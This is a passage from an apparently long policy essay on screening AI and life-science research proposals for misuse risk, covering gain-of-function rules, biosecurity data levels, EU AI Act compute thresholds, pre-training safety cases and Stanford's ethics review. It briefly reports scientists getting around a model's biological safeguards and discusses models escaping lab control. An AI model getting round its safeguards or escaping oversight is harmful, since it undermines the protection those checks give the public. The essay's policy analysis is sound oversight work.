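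A funder who filters proposals by searching for the phrase would waste time on harmless cancer research and also miss most of the dangerous work. The team found 62 papers in which scientists had moved a worrying genetic sequence into a different microbe and given that microbe a new ability to cause disease. Only 12 of the papers used the phrase in the title or abstract.

Expert readers do better, but they don't always agree. Three biodefence professionals, each with more than 15 years of experience, assessed 22 papers on viruses. They agreed that nine described dangerous gain-of-function research and six did not, but split on the other seven. The 22 papers may have been harder than average, so the result is not an error rate for the whole field. But these experts were reading finished papers, while a reviewer with only a proposal has to guess the results as well as classify them.

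*A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (September 2026), a working paper from the American policy research institute RAND, recommends that federal agencies address this inconsistency by adopting defined criteria for dangerous gain-of-function research. It also recommends an objective, transparent way of applying the criteria that both human experts and AI systems could use. Because the framework starts from the policy's own definition, it would more consistently flag the kind of research the policy already covers, but would presumably not flag research the definition leaves out, including most AI projects.

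Consistent criteria might also help outsiders check the reviewers. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Department of Health and Human Services does not always share key information about its risk reviews with the public. The new national body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, though it may omit sensitive details.

The list may still prohibit useful work. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports warnings from infectious-disease experts that limits on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The policy partly addresses this concern. Reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures, and agencies can request a faster review in a declared health emergency or where national security requires it.

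### Why work done on computers is mostly exempt

The U.S. Government policy deals separately with in silico research, which scientists do entirely on computers. If a proposal includes plans to create or modify an organism from a computer-generated design, the normal rules apply. But the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person of concern. The White House science office is to convene an interagency group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet, but the policy sets no deadline for the group and gives it no stated power over individual projects.

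This arrangement is looser than the one it replaced. Pannu and colleagues note that in 2024 the same office recommended oversight of computational models that could help someone design new biological agents or more dangerous pandemic pathogens.

There is a sensible case for the exemption. A design on a computer cannot infect anyone, and it may not work. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that someone has to make and test an AI-generated DNA sequence before anybody knows whether it is useful or dangerous. That physical step is a convenient place for controls. Under a policy released on 5 November 2026, scientists with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, which check the customer and the sequence. With controls there, a funder can leave thousands of harmless modelling projects alone.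 The exemption matters because the July policy defines life-science research broadly enough to include bioinformatics, the use of computers to analyse biological data.

The exemption is weak because the person who trains a model need not be the person who uses it. An honest team could design its software with federal money, publish it and never touch a virus. Someone else could then take the design to a laboratory that receives no federal funds, where neither the July policy nor the new rules on buying DNA would apply. Screening of DNA orders may also fail. The Congressional Research Service cites a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, that current tools might not detect dangerous sequences designed by AI.

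The exemption is also likely to matter more as the software improves. Pannu and colleagues say the basic aim of biological AI models is to make laboratory work much easier, or to do on a computer what scientists can now do only with cells and organisms. If the models succeed, more of the difficult work will happen in the exempt stage. The government does not seem to regard that stage as harmless. It includes information hazards (harm from the spread of knowledge) in its definition of negative consequences, and it denies funding to an otherwise exempt computational project if a listed country is involved.

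These objections support asking questions about computational projects more than prohibiting them. Uncertainty about whether a design will work is a good reason not to ban the software, but a much weaker reason to fund a model trained on dangerous viruses without asking who will receive it. The policy could have required closer monitoring of a small class of computational projects, but it leaves even that decision to a group that has not yet shown what it will do.

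### Lists for biological AI

Several researchers have tried to describe that small class. Pannu and colleagues match each established category of risky experiment with a "capability of concern", something an AI model might do to help bring about the same result. One example is designing virus variants that evade immunity, which was the only capability on their list that scientists had fully achieved and validated when they wrote in 2025. Researchers had explored others, such as designing more toxic molecules, only on computers.

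The first priority would be any capability that could help create something transmissible enough to cause a pandemic in people, or similar outbreaks in animals, plants or the environment. Toxins and pathogens that don't spread would come later, because the harm they do is limited. Pannu and colleagues expect most biological research to pose minimal risk and want tests that let beneficial work proceed easily.

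Their proposal concerns tests of finished models before release, so a funder would have to adapt it. A reviewer can ask whether a project is meant to produce one of these capabilities, or is likely to, and can make funding for the final phase conditional on a test. But the capability is difficult to measure even after training. Testing whether a new virus design works may require building the virus, which creates the danger that the test should prevent. The US government has asked for harmless substitutes for such tests.

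A funder can check data more easily than capabilities. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from them.

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything from the vast majority of biological data, which the other levels don't name | No restrictions |
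| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus | Managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users must also prove who they are |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause illness or resist immunity and medicines | Approval for each use, in a secure computing environment |
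| BDL-4 | What makes a variant of a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Advance screening, in a secure computing environment |

Bloomfield and colleagues propose that researchers classify their data before collecting them, and that a committee check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. They also want an independent appeals process, and they would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak. The proposal suits the selection stage well. Its main limit is that the rules would cover only newly created data, so they would not apply to a team that planned to train a model on virus sequences already in public databases.

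The levels also rest on the assumption, which may be wrong, that a model's abilities stay close to the information in its training data. Early experiments in which developers left out viral data give this some support. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models predict how well a virus will do from genetic sequences alone, without laboratory measurements of its behaviour. If models can generalise widely from such limited data, BDL-1 would contain much more dangerous material than its place in the table suggests, and the framework would need revision.

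The two proposals differ somewhat, although they share several authors. Pannu and colleagues argue against organising tests of AI around named pathogens, while Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that name particular virus families, types of data and quantities, because vague standards leave too much to the judgement of local committees. Both positions are reasonable for their own purposes, but the second suggests that a test of consequences tends to turn back into a list once somebody has to apply it to hundreds of projects.

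Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security contributed to both papers, and their proposals would extend oversight well beyond the July policy. The data levels would apply to research that involves no laboratory work, and to all scientists, however they are funded. The U.S. Government policy requires an institution that takes federal life-science money to report risky projects that it pays for from other sources, but only strongly encourages a company with no federal money to follow similar procedures. The government accepts that stopping all such research would require legislation. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore ask Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write binding rules, with funding agencies filling the gap if Congress is slow. They add that the system can work in the long run only if other countries with major biological laboratories adopt similar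 rules.

### Specialised tools or general models

All these proposals assume that the danger lies mainly in specialised software. Peppin and colleagues examined both language models and specialised biological tools in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). They considered the evidence on both immature and saw no immediate risk from either, so their review does not show that specialised tools deserve more attention. Zakaria's presentation of work at RAND Europe, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2026), treats biological design tools as a different kind of threat from language models. Misuse of the design tools might include developing new pathogens or getting around existing countermeasures.

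Funders have obvious reasons to concentrate on specialised tools. A tool that designs viral proteins has a recognisable purpose, a specialised dataset and a fairly small group of users. Restricting it would not affect the millions of people who use language models to write letters or correct code.

The objection is that general models may now offer some of the same help. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that general-purpose models already add to the danger, and they want better tests of whether such models can guide users through the key elements of success. A general model can also make specialised tools easier to operate. Pannu and colleagues saw early signs of this, and expected less experienced researchers to use increasingly powerful biological tools as a result. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic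 reported in September 2026 that working scientists had got around its models' biological safeguards. Anthropic did not claim that they intended harm, but they evidently found a general model useful for sensitive biology.

A list of specialised projects cannot deal with general improvements in capability. Suppose a laboratory proposes to improve reasoning in a general model and uses no pathogen data beyond what is in ordinary textbooks. An outcome screen would clear the project unless reviewers had strong grounds to expect it to produce a listed biological ability. If they flagged it on the grounds that better reasoning helps with everything, they would have to flag every similar project, and the list would no longer be narrow. Supporters of the list can reply that controls on specialised tools still remove one source of help. That seems right, provided nobody treats passing the screen as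 proof that a general model is safe.

### Whether the method works outside biology

Biologists began with a result that almost everyone wants to avoid, yet they have revised their rules repeatedly since the Fink report. Cyberattacks and surveillance have no comparable agreed list. The closest equivalents are the categories AI companies use for their own models. The Congressional Research Service describes a framework OpenAI published in May 2026 and a policy proposal Anthropic released in June. Both include cyber offence, biological weapons and loss of control, but neither includes surveillance.

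A cyber list could borrow the two-part test from biology. Reviewers might flag a project if it could produce software that spreads by itself, hides from defenders or disables industrial equipment, and if the damage could extend to hospitals or power supplies. Most computer security research would not meet both conditions. But the test would also flag some of the best defensive work, because people who protect a network need to know how an intruder would hide in it. Defensive and offensive work are harder to separate here than in biology, where a more dangerous virus and a vaccine against it are different objects, because the same discovery of a software flaw can be used to repair the flaw or exploit it.

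Software also lacks the physical step that makes the in silico exemption plausible in biology. Somebody who designs a virus on a computer still has to obtain DNA and grow the virus. An attack program needs only a computer and a target, so exempting purely computational work would exempt almost the entire cyber field. Cyber reviewers would have to examine the software itself and flag it according to what it does without human help and how much damage it could do before anyone stopped it.

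Dangerous surveillance research is hard to list because people disagree about which results are bad. Few governments want a more contagious influenza virus to spread, but many want better ways of identifying people in a crowd, and some will use them lawfully against criminals and unlawfully against journalists. The harm can also build up gradually, one camera network at a time, so it would probably never meet a threshold designed for pandemics. A funder could still write a list for its own grants that included, for example, recognising people without their knowledge or inferring their ethnicity from video. This would be a legitimate choice about how to spend its money, but the list would reflect the funder's political values more than any expert consensus, and applicants should be able to read it before they apply.

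Any such list can also become outdated. One written in the early 1990s would probably have included encryption. The biological policy requires a review at least every four years, but AI changes a lot in that time, so a list for cyber research would need more frequent revision, by people with the authority to remove entries as well as add them.

### Verdict on the five sample proposals

Someone who holds this view would clear the cheaper way to train language models, because it leads to no listed result. The genome model is the most likely of the five to be flagged, since it would be trained on data from viruses that infect humans and might help predict which variants evade immunity. Reviewers would probably let it proceed with restrictions on the most sensitive data and a test before release, although the July policy alone would prohibit it only if an entity of concern took part. The verdict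 on the vulnerability-finding agent depends on a list that nobody has agreed on, but under a sensible one reviewers might clear an agent that only finds and reports flaws and flag one that also breaks into systems. The system for recognising people across cameras would pass unless the funder had already put that ability on its own list. The project to automate AI research would also pass, because faster research is not in itself a dangerous result. People who worry about general capabilities will find this decision the hardest to accept, since the same system could speed up work on viruses and cyberattacks.

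## The view that capability matters more than purpose

People who prefer a capability screen would probably flag the project to automate AI research first. They accept Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a model able to write an ordinary email can also write a phishing email, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that a reviewer should ask how much ability a project would add and ignore its purpose. If harmless and harmful tasks depend on the same ability, a project that strengthens it helps with both, whatever the applicants want it for.

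On this view, the hazard comes from systems that are both general and powerful, because they can serve purposes that neither their makers nor a reviewer thought of. A chess program that beats every human is powerful but can do nothing else. Early chatbots could discuss any subject, but too badly to help a criminal.

Few people defend the view in such a pure form, but European lawmakers adopted part of it after they tried to classify AI by purpose and found a kind of model that did not fit.

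### How the EU came to classify models by capability

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that sorted systems mainly by their intended purpose. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and imposed strict rules on "high-risk" ones, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Software that ranked holiday photographs would have faced almost no rules, even if it was similar to software that ranked job applicants.

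The final EU AI Act still uses intended purpose for such systems. The definition that accompanies *Article 2* defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documents. These documents therefore largely determine the system's category, much as an applicant's statement does in a purpose screen.

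This arrangement failed for general-purpose models because their makers could honestly decline to name a purpose. The same language model can rank job applicants, mark exams and suggest recipes. Under the 2021 draft, a small firm that built a recruitment tool on such a model would have carried most of the burden, despite knowing little about how the model was trained. The problem became hard to ignore when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating.

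The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, kept the purpose categories for AI systems and added separate duties for makers of general-purpose models. All of them must meet basic duties, such as complying with European copyright law. Makers of the most advanced or influential models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". Under the European Commission's guidance, these include risks to safety and fundamental rights, as well as the loss of control over a model.

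The European Commission's page *Article 51*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, contains the test for the second group. A model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which means abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers.

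The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The EU AI Act's *AI Act Documents* list the criteria, which include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the size and quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. A maker whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is an exception. The classification never depends on what the maker wants the model to do.

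One of the Act's research exemptions depends on purpose. Article 2 excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also excludes research, testing and development on any model before the model reaches the market or goes into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. Purpose may therefore help determine whether the Act applies at all, although it doesn't affect how the Act classifies a model.

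This makes the Act an imperfect example of screening before research begins. A company that plans to sell a very large model does not need permission to start. It must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which can happen during training. It is less clear whether the Act covers models that never leave the laboratory. On one legal reading, internal use brings a model under the Act unless the laboratory developed it solely for scientific research. A system built to automate AI research could be hard to classify, since research is its purpose and its owner may never offer it to anyone else.

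### What computing power can reveal in advance

A compute threshold is attractive largely because someone can apply it to a plan. According to the introductory notes to the EU AI Act, training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the computing power beforehand, so they can know whether a model will cross the threshold before they finish training it. The calculation is simple. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second in total, and reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days.

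A reviewer who knows the model's design can check the answer another way. Training most language models takes roughly six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of a word in the training text). A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^25. If the chips in the budget and the design in the proposal give very different totals, the reviewer can ask why.

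But computing power is an input and doesn't show which abilities a model will have, so a rule based on it still needs somebody to judge what the model can do. The European Commission ran into this problem with a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, which it uses to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. According to its *General FAQ*, that figure corresponds to a model with a billion parameters and a large dataset, but a model above it may still lack the necessary generality. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the Commission's example of a model that crosses the threshold but can only transcribe speech competently.

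Efficiency gains cause a different problem for a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations. If better methods each year halved the computing power needed for a given level of ability, then after three years a team could match a 10^25-operation model with an eighth as many operations, or 1.25 × 10^24. The threshold would be too high to catch the new model. Meanwhile, companies with bigger computers would train many models above 10^25 that were far from the best, so the threshold would also be too low to single out the most capable ones.

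Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including improvements in algorithms and hardware. Whether the threshold should move up or down depends on which risks the law is meant to cover. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the category covers the most advanced models at a given time, or models with an equivalent impact, and may change as society adapts. If the concern is surprises from the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as those models grow. But if a certain level of ability is enough to help someone make a weapon, it stays dangerous after better models appear, and the threshold should fall as that level takes less compute to reach. Adaptation could justify removing an older model from the category, but only if people have in fact adapted.

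A compute threshold can also miss what happens after the main training run. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a firm modifying somebody else's model usually takes on a maker's duties only if it uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the firm can't find out or estimate that amount, and the original model carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 floating-point operations. A team could adapt an existing model for computer intrusion with far less compute. Compute can reasonably guide which projects get a closer look, but low compute is a poor reason to clear a project.

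### Measuring what a project adds

A more direct approach is to estimate the ability itself. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) worried that researchers trying to make AI safer, including those working against malicious use, often make models more capable by accident. They called this side effect a capabilities externality.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use truthfulness as one example. A team can make a model more truthful by improving its accuracy, its calibration (how well its confidence matches how often it is right) or its honesty. Greater accuracy helps with almost any task, including harmful ones, so they advise a team that wants a clear gain in safety to work on calibration and honesty.

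They propose first measuring how far a method advances a particular safety goal, such as noticing unusual inputs. The next step is to measure its effect on tests of general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, or scores in Atari video games. A good safety project improves safety relative to general ability, and an especially cautious one leaves general ability roughly unchanged. Safety and general ability often rise together, but the researchers' own results for detecting unusual images suggest that they don't have to.

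Hendrycks and Mazeika also consider teams that claim the purest motives and want to get ahead of less scrupulous rivals. They find it highly dubious that anyone could reliably keep a large lead, and think more money for safety research might reduce risk further. This argument is close to the central claim of the capability view, since it gives good intentions little weight. But they describe capability's effects on safety as mixed, because a more intelligent model can avoid mistakes as well as cause deliberate damage.

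Some evidence supports doing this early. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that about 75 per cent of safety-critical decisions occur early in a system's development. The report was about aircraft, so the figure may not carry over to AI. Their two measurements also require a working method, so a funder choosing among proposals would have to rely on pilot experiments or the record of similar projects.

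To use the proposal on all AI research, a funder would need to make a larger change and count ordinary benefits as well as safety. A project to detect cancer may have no safety goal, so a strict comparison of safety with capability would give it no credit for saving lives. Hendrycks and Mazeika avoid this difficulty because they expect other researchers to go on improving general abilities, but a funder may have to choose between safety research and that other work.

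### Funding protection first

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Technology Development*, ask funders to think about the order in which technologies arrive. Some technologies reduce the danger from others. A safety technology makes a risky product less likely to cause harm, a defensive technology protects people from it, and a substitute, such as low-carbon energy, offers a similar benefit with less risk. Funders can bring these technologies forward, delay the ones that increase risk, or do both.

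Developing protections sooner appeals to funders because it does not require them to refuse anybody. They also have many protections to choose from. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its priorities include tools that help defenders repair software faster, better screening of DNA orders, and filters that keep weapons-related material out of training data. On cyberattacks, it says that evaluation and defence should move ahead of offence.

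Models that anyone can download are an estimated 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, which is less time than a typical research grant lasts.

The approach depends on knowing which technologies protect people, and a tool's label is not enough to determine that. Bengio and colleagues report that new AI models have increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. This protects users if the software's maintainers get the results first and have the staff to act on them. Otherwise, the same research gives attackers more vulnerabilities to exploit. A funder would therefore need to pay for the repairs as well as the tool.

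### Two projects compared

Suppose a laboratory can fund only one of two projects this year. The reasoning project would improve a model's ability to work through long problems, and the applicants want to use it to diagnose rare diseases. This project would bring the total computation used on the model to 7 × 10^24 operations. The detector project would use 2 × 10^25 operations to train a large new model to recognise when customers are using AI agents to break into computer networks.

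The laboratory's current model scores 60 on a set of general tests and catches 70 of 100 simulated attacks. Pilot work suggests that the reasoning project would produce a model that scores 72 and catches 71 attacks, and that the detector project would produce one that scores 61 and catches 90.

| Rule | Reasoning project | Detector project |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose screen | Clear, since the purpose is medical | Clear, since the purpose is protective |
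| Outcome screen | Clear, unless reviewers expect a listed result | Clear, on the same condition |
| Compute threshold of 10^25 | Clear | Flag |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika's balance | Flag, for 12 points of general ability and 1 more attack caught | Favour, for 1 point of general ability and 20 more attacks caught |
| Differential technology development | Fund later, perhaps once the detector works | Fund first |

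The compute threshold and the balance give opposite results for the two projects, although neither depends on the applicants' purpose. The detector needs a lot of computing power for a narrow ability, while the reasoning project needs less for a broad improvement. The EU's rules might not cover the detector, for the same reason that they don't cover a model that only transcribes speech.

The numbers make the balance look more exact than it is. A point on a general test and a simulated attack have no common unit, and the laboratory could change the ratio by choosing easier attacks. The gap between the projects is so wide that their order would probably stay the same under different tests. The order of two closer proposals might change, and applicants would soon learn which tests made their proposals look better.

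### Safety cases before training

The largest training runs take place inside companies, where no outside funder chooses among proposals. A recent OpenAI proposal shows what a capability screen might look like there. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and rewards for success strengthen the behaviour that led to them. OpenAI's stated aspiration is for the documentation to amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

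Earlier that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company already prepared safety cases before frontier runs that it expected to raise a model's capabilities meaningfully, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. The expected gain in capability triggers the safety case, regardless of whether the company wants the model for medicine or office work.

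Bu (2026), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the proposed review. The training team explains how it will discourage bad behaviour, contain the model and monitor it. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, to which the team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom can veto the run. Training also pauses automatically if staff fail to acknowledge a priority alert in time.

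A dissenting report would be useful to almost any funding panel, since applicants rarely volunteer the best arguments against themselves. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model. OpenAI proposes to give auditors enough access to check the case, which would help if the auditors were independent and could publish their findings.

A deeper difficulty with making a safety case before a run is that the improved system doesn't exist yet and nobody has settled who will use it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to development, including training. This makes sense for dangers inside the laboratory, because a company knows its own computers and can argue that a model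 won't escape from them. It knows much less about what a fraudster might do with the model a year later. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, so a run could pass this review and still produce a model that needs strict controls against misuse.

OpenAI took the idea further on 30 November, after a pause in training its most capable models. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a series of capability thresholds for the whole industry. Developers would show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each one. To measure capability, the company favours perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. For example, a model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity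 of 4.

Perplexity is a closer measure of ability than a count of arithmetic operations, and it reflects efficiency gains that a compute threshold would miss. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A threshold based on perplexity alone could therefore clear the reasoning project in the example above.

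### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for special attention to research on automating AI development. In a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among those who signed. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

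Automated AI development is a general research direction, not tied to any particular victim or weapon. In the open letter that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories single it out because it could accelerate progress. They write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that the resulting acceleration is hard to predict.

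A purpose test would add little to the screening of automated research. One laboratory may want to find medicines sooner and another may want to make AI safer, but either one's system could also speed up work on everything else. If two years of progress took six months, defenders such as hospitals would have a quarter of the time to replace their vulnerable software, whatever the laboratory's reasons for going faster.

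To turn the letter into a screen, someone would still have to decide how much automation counts, which is the hardest part. Bengio and colleagues report that developers already use AI to automate major parts of their internal safety and oversight work, so a rule that flagged any use of AI in AI research would flag much of what these companies do, including work meant to reduce risk. A workable rule might depend on how much of a research project would go ahead without a person choosing the next step.

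The signatures are good evidence that many insiders are worried, but weaker evidence of how large the danger is, and the signatories' employers might benefit from rules that newer competitors would find harder to meet. Still, people rarely ask for their own field to be slowed, so the request should be taken seriously.

### Does the screen select anything?

Nearly every AI proposal promises to make something work better. If reviewers treat added capability as the hazard, they might flag every proposal, which would be no more useful than flagging none. Williams-Jones warns that people sometimes use the idea of dual use to justify broad restrictions without careful analysis, and a capability screen seems especially open to that abuse.

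Supporters reply that very large projects are rare. In 2024 the European Commission said only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk, though it expected this might change. The number of projects to review depends heavily on where the threshold is set. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the lower threshold of 10^23 operations, and another 126 that might exceed it. Reviewers could study a few dozen training runs closely, but with several hundred, the reviews would start to become routine paperwork.

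This is a good reply for a regulator or a large laboratory, but it creates the opposite problem for a university funder. Perhaps none of the funder's applicants can afford 10^25 operations, in which case a compute threshold would clear every proposal, including a cheap experiment that led to a better training method for everybody. The funder could instead rank proposals by how much general ability reviewers expect each to add, and read the top few closely. This would always select some proposals for closer review, but it would rely on a judgement that experts may dispute instead of a number anyone can check.

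Reviewers also need to be able to act on a flag. If a project uses dangerous virus data, they can ask the team to leave the data out, but if it is risky because it would make a model better at reasoning, the team can't remove the reasoning. The remaining options are mostly general ones, such as keeping the model file secure, testing the model at intervals, limiting early access or waiting until a defence is ready. These are worthwhile for a few powerful systems, but for forty small university projects they would take a lot of time and probably prevent very little.

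### How the five sample proposals would rank

A reviewer who held this view would rank the system that automates AI research first, and would ask for close monitoring or a delay even though the laboratory expects it to help with safety. The cheaper way to train language models would come second because it would let everyone get more capability from the same budget, although the experiments might be too small to cross any compute threshold. The reviewer would flag the agent that finds software vulnerabilities if the company planned to improve the underlying model's planning and coding, but would give it less attention if it only connected an existing model to new tools. The system that recognises people across cameras would rank low because it does one kind of task, even if a police state would want it. The genome model would rank low for the same reason. This is the opposite of its result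 under the outcome screen, and it is hard to defend when the training data come from viruses that infect humans.

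## The view that each project should be reviewed and adjusted

A funder who flags the genome model can refuse the money or ask for changes to the project. The team could leave out some of the virus data, keep the finished model on its own servers, or take on a colleague who knows how people misuse such tools. Supporters of project review see changes like these as the main reason to screen proposals. They would consider a review process successful even if it refused no projects, as long as it improved many of them.

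Reviewers who work this way need less foresight than those who run an outcome screen or a capability screen. They have to find the weak points in one plan while the applicants can still fix them easily, rather than rank forty proposals by danger or predict which will produce a listed result. The best-documented attempt to do this for AI research began at Stanford University in 2020.

### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

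Institutional review boards at American universities protect people who take part in experiments. Federal rules tell these boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn, so a project that trains a model on existing data may get no ethical review. A group that included a computer scientist, a philosopher, a political scientist and a medical ethicist set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) to fill this gap. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the program's first year, when it reviewed proposals for grants from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI).

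Applicants write a statement of at least a page, in two parts. The first describes the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. The second sets out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explains how the applicants' own design applies them. Applicants are asked to imagine somebody else building on the work, or a company they don't control copying it. The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a danger and then argue that it was unlikely.

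HAI first judges all proposals on merit and forwards only those it wants to fund. At least two professors then read each proposal and its statement, one from the same broad field and one from a different field. Each gives a score from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very concerned) and writes comments. Applicants see only the comments. The panel meets to discuss the projects that worry it most, and either clears a project or asks the team to reply. The first comments are anonymous and the panel's chairs handle the later correspondence, so that reviewers don't fall out with colleagues.

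HAI releases no money until the review ends. The panel can recommend against funding as a last resort, but HAI makes the final decision. In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It asked all six of the large teams and ten of the seed teams to reply, and three teams had to do so more than once. It eventually supported all 41.

### What the panel changed

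The panel's effect on possible misuse varied a good deal. One seed project aimed to measure stress at work non-invasively. The applicants saw that oppressive employers and governments might use the sensor to monitor people, but offered little more than a promise to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, the team replied with a plan to protect its data, which did not cover what might happen once a company sold the sensor. The researchers eventually agreed to explain the privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. These explanations may influence other engineers, but they probably won't deter an employer who wants to monitor stress.

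Another team planned to build models that interpret images of the Earth for environmental purposes. The team acknowledged that authoritarian states could use the models for mass surveillance, but thought the added risk was small because such states already had the resources to collect the data needed to train similar models. The panellists objected that acknowledging the risk did nothing to prevent it. They suggested gathering evidence on existing surveillance in each area, but cleared the project without requiring a response.

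The review seems to have gone further with a project led by Sarah Billington, a civil engineer, on buildings that sense and respond to their occupants' feelings. According to Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI’s Negative Impact* (2021), the panel worried that an employer could use the sensors to monitor staff. Billington's team began looking for new ways to combine and anonymise the data, and expanded its research into what people want done with such information. Supporters of project review hope for this kind of change because it is much harder to misuse a person's readings if the building never records them individually than if its owner has only promised not to look at them.

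### How much the evaluation can show

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects, and 23 answered. Of these, 58 per cent said the review had influenced their project's design, as did 67 per cent of those whom the panel had asked to reply. All were willing to go through the process again, though 37 per cent of those not asked to reply would do so only if a funder required it. *Ethics and society review*, the version published in a scientific journal, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent for the 58 per cent figure. The sample is therefore too small to establish whether the review influences most projects or only a large minority.

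The interviews give more detail on what "influenced" meant. Of 16 researchers, four named a specific change they had made, and two of those called it significant. Six were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later. Five reported no change. The remaining researcher thought the panel's comments could have made a difference, but even though the review took place at the funding stage, the team had already collected the data the comments concerned.

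All of this evidence comes from what researchers said about themselves. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure anyone's attitudes beforehand, and that a few applicants had chosen this grant programme because of the review. They used interviewers from outside the ESR and HAI, which should have made criticism easier. But the study had no comparison group, and the survey left out the six large projects, all of which had to respond to the panel. No one tested whether the altered projects were harder to misuse, which is what a funder would most like to know.

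The panel's written comments are evidence that doesn't depend on the researchers' opinions. On 26 of the 35 seed projects, panellists raised at least one issue that the applicants had missed. Misuse came up in ten of the applicants' statements and in eight sets of panel comments. But the panel suggested specific remedies in only six cases, and several researchers complained that it was better at finding problems than at solving them. One of them, in medicine, wanted help judging how serious each problem was and whether the benefits outweighed it.

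### Five years later

The organisers reported on a longer period in a letter to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a large US government funder of basic research. By then, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the ESR had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million. Bias was the most common risk, at 80 per cent of projects, followed by deliberate misuse, at 61 per cent. The risk of worsening existing inequalities was slightly less common than misuse.

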